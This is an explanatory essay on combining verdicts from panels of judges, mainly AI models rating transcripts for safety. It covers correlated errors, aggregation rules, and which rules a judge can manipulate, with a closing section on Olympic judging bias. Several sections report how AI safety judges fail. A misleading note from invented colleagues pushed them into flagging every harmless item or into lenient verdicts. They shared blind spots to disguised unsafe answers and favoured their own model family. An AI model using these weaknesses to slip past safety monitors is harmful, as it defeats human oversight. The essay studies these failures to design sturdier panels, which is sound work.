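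The panel beat its best member in only one collection, MNLI, and the 0.2-point margin is within the noise. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because nobody can tell which judge is best without knowing the right answers. On MNLI the average judge scored 67.5 percent, so a team picking one judge at random would have gained 4.5 points on average by using all nine.

All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9 percent of them, giving the same wrong label on the other 29. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong label. Two independent judges who are each right 67.5 percent of the time, and who split their errors evenly between the two wrong labels, would be right about 90 percent of the time when they agree. Agreement among all nine was therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges.

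Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of judges to 1.94. Dropping any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate.

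For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human raters are worth 5.8 independent ones on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These figures imply correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, less than half of those between the models. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten of the hundred labels available for each item, rather than following the same ten people across items. A fixed panel of colleagues who trained together and read the same papers may well have higher correlations.

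Kohli tested whether three alternatives to majority voting could recover the lost information. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 89.5 percent, closing about a tenth of the gap to the independent prediction, but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0 to 70.7 percent. Weighting judges by their past accuracy gained at most 0.2 points. Weighting them to offset their measured correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

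### More judges, or different ones?

Larger panels have similar numbers of effective judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three collections of language problems and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective judges. The judges in *RoPoLL* had correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, which would limit a panel of any size to at most 2.0 effective judges. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model on one benchmark. For a small Qwen model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy from only 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

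A panel can still beat its best judge when the effective number of judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, measured only 2.6 effective judges, yet the panel outperformed every member. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three versions of one AI classifier were right 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time. A panel seems to improve most on its members when they are about equally good. If one judge is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it. That may have happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best model scored 90.5.

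A panel's membership therefore matters more than its size. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This raised their measure of the variety in the panel's errors by 25 to 56 percent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the removed judges ranked among the six most accurate and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strong judges were redundant because they failed on the same items. However, a team needs items with known answers to find such swaps.

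Another option is to give one judge a different kind of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges read computer programs and vote on whether they were correct. When the vote was 4–3, Shu replaced one vote on the winning side with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Accuracy rose from 82.4 to 85.6 percent, even though adding the test result did not measurably change the effective number of judges. The test result alone was right 87.6 percent of the time. The comparison favors the tests because they came from the same set that defined a correct program, but it suggests that a panel of judges who only read gains more from adding someone who runs an experiment than from adding another reader.

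### Do these results apply to safety panels?

Kohli's judges compared short texts. None had to decide whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and no study in this area has measured the correlation between human experts' judgments on that question. People also disagree on language inference items, so some of the judges' "errors" are defensible readings. Such readings can't fully explain the low effective number of judges, which was still only 2.67 on MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

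The closest evidence comes from judges of harmful text, which also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models label prompts, answers and dialogues as safe or unsafe. The panel flagged an item when at least four models labeled it unsafe. On average, a single model wrongly flagged 36.4 percent of harmless items. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have wrongly flagged 8.6 percent, but it flagged 21.6 percent. Li and colleagues also measured less variety in errors on toxic comments than on any of their language problems.

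Safety judges can also share a blind spot. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test of seven safety judges, all seven missed most of the unsafe answers that hid their content in one particular way. No quota can help in such a case, because there are hardly any flags to count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also raises doubts about judges' competence. It tested AI safety judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests, in which someone deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. If judges are right less than half the time on some kinds of attack, a larger panel will do worse on those attacks.

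The figure of about two effective judges is a reasonable guess for a panel of AI models that read the same transcript. A panel can replace this guess with a measurement by having its judges rate a few hundred earlier cases with known answers. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

### Rules that account for the correlation

Some researchers have had more success than Kohli with rules that model how judges' ratings depend on each other. Suppose two judges each flag 60 percent of dangerous systems and 45 percent of safe ones, so either flag alone is weak evidence of danger. But if a harmless quirk of style alarms both judges, their flags might coincide on 40 percent of safe systems and only 20 percent of dangerous ones. Two flags would then be evidence of safety, and counting votes would give the wrong answer.

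*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) accounts for shared mistakes with a model from the physics of magnets. Each judge has a tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a coupling, which is positive if they tend to vote yes together. Both can differ between dangerous and safe items. An algorithm alternates between guessing the true labels and re-estimating the tendencies and couplings, then calculates which label makes the observed votes more likely.

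With six judges, the method labelled 79 percent of toxic and non-toxic comments correctly, against 69 percent for majority voting. It also beat majority voting at judging whether a passage answers a question (90 percent to 80) and whether a summary is accurate (68 percent to 60). A later version with ten judges, which Balasubramanian and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference, beat a weighted vote on toxicity by about ten points. The method doesn't need any correct answers, but it needs many items. With six judges it has to estimate 12 tendencies and 30 couplings, and the team used 1,000 to 3,000 items for each task.

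*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a mixture of the item's true quality, which all judges perceive to some extent, and hidden factors such as length or style that sway several judges at once. It uses the correlations between judges to separate these influences, then weights the judges by how closely they track quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues first presented this approach at a 2025 workshop as *From Many Voices to One*. They tested it on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its error was 5 to 33 percent lower than that of a plain average. For toxic comments, it was 78 percent accurate, against 69 for majority voting. When judges had to pick the safer of two answers, one version of CARE scored 73 percent and the other 69, compared with 70 for majority voting and 73.5 for an older method, MACE.

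By default, CARE treats the hidden factor that moves the judges' scores most as quality. This is risky for a safety panel because, if all the judges are swayed mainly by how politely a model refuses, CARE will measure politeness instead of safety and give the most weight to the judges who are most easily swayed. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking for this with a small set of human-rated items.

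These gains don't refute Kohli, who tested neither method in full and compared panels with their best member. The main results of both papers omit that comparison. But the gains show that the effective number doesn't limit what a rule can achieve, because the pattern of agreement can contain information that a vote count discards. Both methods suit AI panels that rate thousands of transcripts, but not a panel of five experts who assess a handful of models a year, because they will never produce enough ratings to estimate how they depend on one another.

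### One misleading message, six judges

Independent judges can lose their independence if they all read the same thing before voting. Hu and Qu tested this by having their six models judge each item a second time after reading a short note. In one version of the note, six invented colleagues all gave the wrong verdict. In the control version, they abstained. The items came from six public datasets, 200 from each.

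| | Colleagues abstain | Colleagues give the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, average judge | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| False alarms, panel | 43.0% | 100% |
| Misses, average judge | 8.2% | 22.1% |
| Misses, panel | 6.3% | 7.7% |

After the misleading note, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. The note made so many judges wrong so often that a majority would have flagged nearly all of these items even if the judges' remaining errors had been independent, so correlation was not the main cause. The note broke the theorem's requirement that judges be right more often than not.

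The panel's misses hardly rose, because the models switched to "unsafe" much more readily than to "safe". When a note contradicted a model's verdict, the model switched 75.3 percent of the time if the note called the item unsafe and 16.8 percent of the time if it called the item safe. The two groups contain different items and different mixtures of models, so the gap may not hold for other panels.

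Judges can err towards leniency as well as the caution a safety team might welcome. When a single supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, one model changed 99 percent of its correct verdicts, another changed 76 percent, two changed about a third, and two changed none. Newer models were not reliably more resistant. In a smaller test, misleading colleagues led GPT-4.1 mini to flag 8 to 20 percent of the harmless items it had first called safe, and led the more recent GPT-5.4 mini to flag 12 to 58 percent. In the one model where Hu and Qu could measure the effect, telling it afterwards to think independently recovered fewer than half of the changed verdicts. It is simpler to collect every rating before any judge sees a summary, a discussion or another judge's opinion.

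### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

The item itself can also mislead all the judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two answers was safer, after adding features unrelated to safety to some answers, such as an apology at the start, a made-up source or a friendly closing line. In one test the two answers differed only in the added feature, so the right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answer with the apology almost every time.

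Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then formed three panels that decided by majority vote: one of large models, one of small models, and one of three models chosen partly for their opposing biases. The third panel was the least sensitive to superficial features, and far less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still influenced it. All three panels agreed with human raters 70 or 71 percent of the time, about as often as the best single model.

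The biases of the three hand-picked judges help explain this. When the answers came from different models, Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by a similar amount, so their votes tended to cancel. In the test with identical answers, these two judges both favoured apologies and the third, Command R Plus, was close to neutral, so the majority vote kept the bias. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may have other weaknesses.

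### What correlation does to each rule

To see how correlation affects the rules for numerical ratings, split each judge's error into a part that all judges share, with variance φσ², and a part of their own, with variance (1 − φ)σ². The shared part shifts the mean, the trimmed mean and the median equally, so they differ only in how well they reduce the judges' own errors. With five judges, normal errors and a σ of 1 point, the typical errors are:

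| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of 0.391 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Correlated errors make every rule less accurate, but they narrow the differences between the rules. The median's efficiency rises from 70 to 91 percent and the trimmed mean's from 88 to 97. A panel of similar AI models therefore loses very little accuracy by using a rule that limits a faulty judge's influence.

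The median also protects less against bad ratings when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five judges has a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, three or more judges, enough to make the median badly wrong, fail together 0.9 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.391 and the beta distribution described above, this happens 7.4 percent of the time. In the panel that rated a model 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the four low ratings count as only 1.8 independent opinions against the 9 if they come from AI judges with this correlation.

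The same calculation works for quota rules. Suppose each of five judges misses 30 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

| Flags needed | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.2% | 7.3% | 41% | 24% |
| Three of five | 16% | 27% | 0.9% | 7.4% |

When judges tend to make the same mistakes, letting any single judge raise the alarm still catches more dangerous systems than majority rule does. Compared with judges whose errors are independent, though, this rule misses about 30 times as many dangerous systems, because the judges tend to miss the same ones. It also causes fewer false alarms, because those tend to fall on the same systems too. Majority rule produces more misses and more false alarms than it would with independent errors, and its miss rate of 27 percent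 is barely better than a single judge's 30 percent.

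## Which rules can a judge manipulate?

Judges can also give a wrong rating on purpose. If five judges honestly rate a model's danger 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the mean is 4.2. The judge who believes in a 4 can bring the mean to exactly 4.0 by reporting a 3, and the judge who believes in a 9 can raise it to 4.4 by reporting a 10. Both misreport to bring the mean closer to the rating they consider right, not out of corruption.

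Dietrich and List define manipulation with the other judges' ratings held fixed. A judge can manipulate the result if their honest rating produces a result different from that rating, and some other rating would move the result in the direction of the honest one. A rule is non-manipulable if no judge can do this, whatever ratings the panel gives.

If all five judges exploited the mean as far as the scale allows, the three lowest would report 0 and the other two 10. The mean would be 4.0, and no judge could bring it closer to their honest rating by changing only their own report. This is close to the 4.2 that honest ratings would give, but the reported ratings would show very little about what the judges believe.

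Dietrich and List note that whether judges use such opportunities depends on what they know about the others' ratings and how much they care about being truthful. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, describe wine competitions in which judges score 14 attributes and the total determines the medal. They report strong evidence that judges pick the medal first and then assign points that add up to it.

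### What one judge can do under each rule

The next table takes the judge whose honest rating is 4 and leaves the other ratings at 2, 3, 3 and 9.

| Rule | Result if the judge is honest | Closest the judge can get to 4 | Results within the judge's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.2 | 4.0, by reporting 3 | 3.4 to 5.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.33 | 4.0, by reporting 6 | 2.67 to 5.0 |
| Median | 3 | 3, whatever the report | 3 only |
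| Second highest | 4 | 4, by reporting 4 | 3 to 9 |
| Highest | 9 | 9, by reporting 4 | 9 to 10 |

A judge can manipulate the trimmed mean even though it drops the highest and lowest ratings. If the judge reports 6, the rule drops another judge's 9 as the highest rating, and the remaining 3, 3 and 6 average 4.0. If the judge reports 10, the rule drops the 10 instead and keeps the 9. The average of 3, 3 and 9 is 5.0, which triggers the safeguards.

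Under the last three rules, this judge gains nothing by misreporting. But the last column shows that a judge can move the result furthest under the second-highest rule, even though that rule counts as non-manipulable. An honest judge already gets a 4 under it, while a judge who wants safeguards for some outside reason, perhaps because their firm sells them, can report 10 and raise the result to 9.

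So a judge may have no incentive to misreport and still have a lot of influence over the result. A non-manipulable rule removes the incentive for judges who want the result to be close to their honest rating. Against a judge who wants something else, the panel needs a rule that limits how far one judge can move the result. Under a quantile rule, a judge can move it only between two neighbouring ratings from the rest of the panel. In this example, those two ratings are both 3 for the median, and 3 and 9 for the second-highest rule. But if the other four judges had given 1, 2, 8 and 9, the fifth could have put the median anywhere from 2 to 8.

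### Why the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves room

Balinski and Laraki's *Judge* states a well-known theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. When voters choose among three or more options and may prefer them in any order, any voting rule that always elects a unanimous favourite and doesn't make one voter a dictator will sometimes give someone a reason to misreport. The theorem might seem to rule out non-manipulable rules for a scale from 0 to 10, since the scale has eleven possible results.

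The theorem doesn't apply because judges rating on a scale don't prefer results in just any order. A judge who thinks the rating should be 4 would rather see a 5 than a 6, and a 3 than a 2. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that on either side of the favourite, a judge likes results less the further they are from it. Eleven results can be put in 39,916,800 orders, and only 1,024 of them are single-peaked. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains that ruling out preferences can make honesty the best strategy where it wasn't before, because the situations in which lying helped no longer occur.

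The assumption can fail. Suppose a panel of three takes the median vote to choose between no safeguards, moderate safeguards and strict ones. One judge wants strict safeguards but thinks moderate ones are the worst choice, because they cost money and stop nobody. The other two vote for none and for moderate. If the first judge votes honestly, the median is moderate. If that judge votes for none instead, the median is none, which the judge prefers. This can't happen with a single threshold, because the safeguards either apply or they don't, and the theorem applies only when there are at least three options.

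### Which rules pass?

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules that work for single-peaked preferences when each judge reports only a favourite result, all judges count equally and the result stays within the range of their ratings. Each of them can be built in the same way. Add *n* − 1 fixed ratings, known as phantoms, to the ratings of the *n* judges, and take the median of all 2*n* − 1 numbers. With five judges there are four phantoms:

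| Phantoms | Resulting rule | Result for 2, 3, 3, 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | Median | 3 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | Second highest | 4 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Highest | 9 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | A compromise between the judges and the phantoms | 4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, unless all judges are on the same side of it | 5 |

A judge cannot manipulate these rules. If the result is above the judge's honest rating, reporting a lower number changes nothing, because the honest rating already counts as one of those below the middle. Reporting a higher number can only raise the result further. The same holds in reverse when the result is below the honest rating.

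The last rule in the table could suit a safety panel. As with the highest-rating rule, the result reaches the threshold of 5 as soon as one judge gives a 5 or more. But a lone judge can't push the result above 5, so an exaggerated 10 would trigger the basic safeguards but not a stricter set reserved for results of 8 or more.

Moulin also described the rules that treat judges differently, which *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* (Laraki and Varloot, 2023) uses as its starting point. Every group of judges, including a single judge, has a fixed cap. A group's score is the lowest rating among its members or its cap, whichever is lower, and the final result is the highest score of any group. A panel could therefore set a low cap for a judge with commercial ties alone and normal caps for groups that include that judge and others, and the rule would still be non-manipulable. *New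 Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects the descriptions by phantoms and by groups.

Balinski and Laraki also require the result to rise whenever every judge raises their rating. This rules out phantoms in the middle of the scale, since a phantom at 5 can keep the result at 5 even when every rating rises. The only remaining rules are those that return the *k*th-highest rating, which Balinski and Laraki call order functions. These are the same as the quantile rules, and a panel of five has only five to choose from.

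Dietrich and List ask what a rule needs in order to prevent manipulation. One necessary condition is that the result stays the same when a judge changes their rating to match it. The trimmed mean fails this test. Its result for the five judges is 3.33, but if the judge who gave a 4 switches to 3.33, the result drops to 3.11. A judge in that position who believed the right rating was 3.33 would therefore have to report a 4 to get the result they want.

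The other necessary condition is that when a panel rates several questions, the result on each must depend only on the ratings for that question. The necessary and sufficient conditions are slightly stricter. The result must also stay the same when a rating moves closer to it, and when a judge who agreed with the result changes their rating, the result must not move further than the rating did. The median and the other quantile rules meet all of these conditions.

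### Is the median the hardest to manipulate?

Non-manipulability doesn't favour the median over the highest rating, since both have it. To choose between them, Balinski and Laraki consider judges who simply want a higher or lower result, and count how many could get their way. These are the largest possible numbers for a panel of five:

| Rule | Judges who can raise the result | Judges who can lower it |
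|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Second highest | 4 | 2 |
| Highest | 5 | 1 |

They then assume that nobody knows whether judges will want to push the result up or down, and plan for whichever direction is worse. The middlemost rules do best on that assumption. Under the median, at most three judges in five can move the result the way they want, compared with four under the second-highest rule and all five under the highest.

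A safety panel may know that most of the pressure comes from developers who want low ratings. In that case the last column matters most, and the highest-rating rule has the best number in it. However, under that rule only the judge who saw the danger can lower the result. If a developer persuades the judge who gave the 9 to report 0, the highest rating drops to 4 and the safeguards no longer apply, while the median stays at 3. The argument for the median is therefore strongest when a panel has equal reason to fear pressure in both directions.

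None of these rules fully protects a panel that wants to rank several models. Suppose one judge rates model X at 4 and model Y at 3, while the other two give X a 3 and an 8, and Y a 5 and a 6. The medians are 4 for X and 5 for Y, so Y ranks as more dangerous. The first judge, who considers X more dangerous, can reverse the order by giving X an 8. Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading rule prevents this in all cases. Only order functions guarantee partial protection, meaning that a judge who can raise X's final rating cannot also lower Y's. With averages, a judge can usually do both.

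### Judges who act together

Order functions also resist manipulation by groups. Judges who all think the result is too low can't raise it together, because their ratings are already above it. In the example, the judges who gave 4 and 9 could both report 10 and the median would still be 3. To raise it, they would need help from a judge who rated the model 3 or less, and that judge would be moving the result away from their own view.

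A bribe changes this by giving a judge a new aim. If the panel uses the median, someone would have to bribe two of the four low raters to raise the five judges' result to 5 or more. With the mean, the trimmed mean or the second-highest rule, bribing one would be enough. With the highest-rating rule, the result is already 5 or more.

AI judges can form a bloc without coordinating. If two of the five judges come from one developer and both go easy on that developer's models, just one more low rating makes the median low.

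### AI judges that favour their own family

Researchers have repeatedly found this kind of bias in 2026. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. For each question, every model then ranked all eight answers, which were presented in random order and without names. To separate favouritism from quality, the team compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of it.

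All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by 2.94 places, Claude Opus 5 by 0.97 and the smallest Qwen model by 0.32. The two Qwen models' answers came last overall, but both models still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

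Hiding the authors' names didn't reduce the lean, which was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them on the same 200 questions. The judges probably respond to style or habits of reasoning. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

Scores showed a less uniform pattern than ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less. A strict judge gives everyone low scores, including itself, so these differences reflect both strictness and favouritism, which is why Ansari and colleagues rely on the ranks. If one judge of five inflated its rating by the same proportion of the scale as Gemini did, the mean on a danger scale from 0 to 10 would shift by about 0.27 points, but the median often wouldn't move.

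Judges can also favor other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older open-weight families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, in 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No judge saw its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 percent of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4 percent, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after the team adjusted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers.

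When the team compared different judges on the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges favored their own families equally. Simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. By that measure, the Qwen judge appeared strongly biased, supporting its own family 16 points more than the others, while the Yi judge showed no bias.

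Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as probable to the judge, per word fragment, as other text, and adjusting for this shrank the measured effect by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the reduction as proof that familiarity causes the effect, because something else could make text both more predictable and better liked.

Smaller checks give mixed results on whether judges favour their own output or model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that also read images, every judge favoured its own output, and nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models showed favouritism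 within the family.

All this evidence concerns the quality of answers, not their danger, and a model that prefers its own family's writing won't necessarily overlook that family's hazards. The evidence is still reason enough for a panel to be careful about letting a model rate its own family. A non-manipulable rule doesn't correct this bias, because the judge isn't misreporting its rating, and that rating would be biased under any rule.

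### Does recusal help?

A panel can instead exclude the judge, as *DLawBench* does when a judge and the system under test come from the same vendor. Awuni and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their reference was a panel with one judge from each of the four families. When one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5 percent of the outcomes differed from the reference. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2 to 13.4 percent of the outcomes.

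These figures show that panel membership affects results, but not that recusal makes them more accurate. The reference panel had its own biases, and removing any judge would change the results somewhat. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed which one the judges picked in 55 percent of cases.

Recusal can also make a sound rule manipulable. If one of three judges steps down, the panel may average the other two ratings, as Microsoft's software does. Honest ratings of 4 and 6 then give 5, but the judge who believes the rating should be 4 can get that result by reporting 2. The same problem arises whenever a panel averages two middle ratings. Balinski and Laraki avoid it by always taking the lower of the two middle grades, on a scale where high grades are good. On a danger scale, where high ratings are bad, the equivalent is to take the higher of the two.

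Laraki and Varloot suggest another way to handle judges who cannot rate a candidate, for example because of a conflict of interest. They replace the missing rating with a proxy predicted from what the panel knows about the judge and the candidate. This keeps the panel at full size, but if the prediction uses the judge's ratings of other models, the judge still has some indirect influence on the case they were supposed to stay out of.

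Bringing in a substitute from a family that isn't under test is simpler. For human evaluators, the panel should settle recusals before anyone submits a rating. Otherwise, a developer who learns of the 9 has a strong motive to search that judge's past for a conflict of interest, because a successful challenge would lower the result from 9 to 4 under the highest-rating rule.

### Objections to the median

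Most criticism of median rules concerns elections. Balinski and Laraki proposed "majority judgment", in which voters grade every candidate and the one with the best median wins. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, objects that this amounts to choosing which half of the voters to ignore. In a typical case from De Swart's *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair*, candidate A wins when 51 percent of voters call A excellent, 49 percent would reject A outright, and everyone calls B very good. Balinski and Laraki would reply that A is the only candidate who a majority believes deserves the top grade.

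That reply is weaker for a safety panel. Suppose three of five judges rate a model's danger 1 and the other two rate it 10, while all five rate a second model 2. The first model's median is 1 and the second's is 2, so the second is ranked as more dangerous. A majority did consider the first model nearly harmless, but the panel exists to find out whether it is, and two ratings of 10 are strong evidence that something is wrong.

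De Swart also describes a no-show paradox, in which a voter who prefers X to Y makes Y the winner by voting and grading both poorly. Balinski and Laraki answer that such a voter has a low opinion of both candidates and may be content to see both grades fall. The paradox can't occur when the panel rates a single model, because adding a rating above the median never lowers the median.

Laslier accepts that the median is excellent at resisting manipulation when a group grades one item and its members want the result close to their own view. He criticizes people for assuming that this also holds for choices among several candidates, where it does not. For a panel that rates one model at a time, the serious objection is therefore that the median neglects strong minority ratings. No adjustment to the median can remove this problem, because the median makes exaggeration pointless only by ignoring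 how far a rating lies above the result.

### Protecting the judge who disagrees most

A panel can also choose the result that leaves the least satisfied judge as satisfied as possible. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach for groups that answer several yes-or-no questions, where a member is less satisfied the more of the group's answers differ from their own. It proves that every such rule sometimes lets a member gain by misreporting their answers, so none is strategy-proof. The same is true of rules that make members as equally satisfied as possible.

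On a single scale, the result that minimises the largest distance to any judge is halfway between the lowest and highest ratings. For the five judges it is (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5, so the lone 9 would trigger the safeguards. The two most extreme judges alone determine this result, and both have a reason to exaggerate. The judge who gave the 2 can lower it to 4.5 by reporting 0, and the judge who gave the 9 can raise it to 6 by reporting 10.

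Botan and colleagues find that rules protecting the least satisfied member do resist two cruder tactics. A judge can't gain by staying away or by reporting the exact opposite of what they believe. Rules that equalise satisfaction lack even this protection.

The conflict is less severe for a safety panel than it sounds, because the panel needs to avoid losing warnings, not to satisfy its judges. The highest-rating rule preserves warnings and can't be manipulated, because lower ratings don't pull the result down.

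## What do judged sports show about biased judges?

Judged sports offer some of the best evidence on how many judges want something other than a result close to their honest rating. Judges mark many performances, some by athletes from their own country, so researchers can compare those marks with the rest of the panel's marks for the same performances. Some sports have changed how they combine marks, so researchers can also compare marks from before and after the change.

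### A 5–4 vote in Salt Lake City

The best-known scandal is the pairs figure skating event at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Nine judges marked each pair, but the marks only served to rank the pairs, and the majority's ranking decided the winner. Judges from Russia, Ukraine, Poland, China and France put the Russians Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze first. Judges from the US, Canada, Germany and Japan preferred the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then told officials that the head of her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in return for Russian support for the French couple in ice dance. She later withdrew this. The Russians kept their gold medals, and the Canadians received gold medals too. The International Skating Union (ISU) suspended Le Gougne and the federation's head for three years.

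The voting rule itself was fairly robust. Like the median, a majority vote of nine judges withstands four corrupt ones, and no judge gains by voting against the pair they prefer. But a trade gives a judge a reason outside the event to do so, and in a 5–4 vote one such judge can decide the gold medal.

### Do other judges resist a biased colleague?

In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared figure skating with ski jumping, where five judges mark each jumper's style. He found that judges in both sports gave compatriots higher marks than the rest of the panel did. The bias varied with the stakes, public scrutiny and how subjective the judged quality was. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, cite estimates of this bias ranging from 24 percent of the typical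 spread between judges in dressage to 47 percent in figure skating.

Zitzewitz also compared the marks other judges gave an athlete with and without a compatriot on the panel. In ski jumping, they marked the athlete very slightly lower when a compatriot was judging, which cancelled the advantage. In skating they marked the athlete higher, and Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, attributes most of the benefit of having a compatriot judge to these higher marks. He takes them as evidence of vote trading. He also found that skaters gained when compatriots sat on the panels of other events, which would be hard to explain if judges merely shared a taste for a certain style.

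Zitzewitz found that the international ski federation picks the least biased ski jumping judges for the Olympics, while national skating federations picked the most biased skating judges. Ski jumping judges were also less biased in minor competitions than in major ones, perhaps to protect their chance of an Olympic appointment, while skating judges were more biased in minor competitions. Both sports limited the influence of extreme marks, so having such a rule can't explain why their judges behaved differently. The way judges were selected may explain it, but a comparison of two sports can't rule out other causes, such as the culture among judges.

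Later data cast doubt on the idea that ski jumping judges correct one another. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski studied the seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17 and confirmed the home bias, which was larger among judges from more corrupt countries. They found no sign that the other judges marked a jumper differently when a compatriot of the jumper was on the panel. Either the behaviour had changed or the effect was too small to detect. The effect could be small because four judges can cancel a fifth's bias in a plain average by each lowering their marks by a quarter of it. Small differences can still matter. Halvor Egner Granerud lost a world title in December 2020 by half a point, according to Science Norway.

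### Chance and secrecy

The ISU responded to the 2002 scandal with several measures, some of which it later dropped:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 2002–03 season | A computer draws the judges whose marks count, and the ISU stops showing which judge gave which mark |
| 2004–05 season | Points replace rankings, with a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of nine drawn marks |
| By the 2014 Olympics | The random draw is gone, and all nine judges' marks enter the trimmed mean |
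| 2016–17 season | The ISU publishes each judge's marks under their name again |

The random draw was meant to make a corrupt vote less likely to count. When a computer draws nine of 12 judges, a bribed judge's mark counts with a probability of 9/12, but if it counts, it makes up a ninth of the average instead of a twelfth. Its average influence is therefore 9/12 × 1/9, or 1/12, the same as if all the marks had counted. The draw also raises the variance of the result by a third, from σ²/12 to σ²/9.

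That extra noise affected skaters' placings. Nine judges can be drawn from 12 in 220 ways. The Yale statistician John Emerson worked out how a competition would have ended under different draws. In more than half of them, the skater Elene Gedevanishvili would have finished second or third, higher than she actually did. Zitzewitz describes the average of nine scores as the average of all 12 plus a random number. In Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*, Emerson recommends using all 12 scores.

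The case for anonymity was stronger, because a judge whose vote is secret can promise it to a buyer and then vote differently, which makes the promise worth less. Secret ballots in elections work the same way. But secrecy also prevents the public, journalists and researchers from noticing a biased judge.

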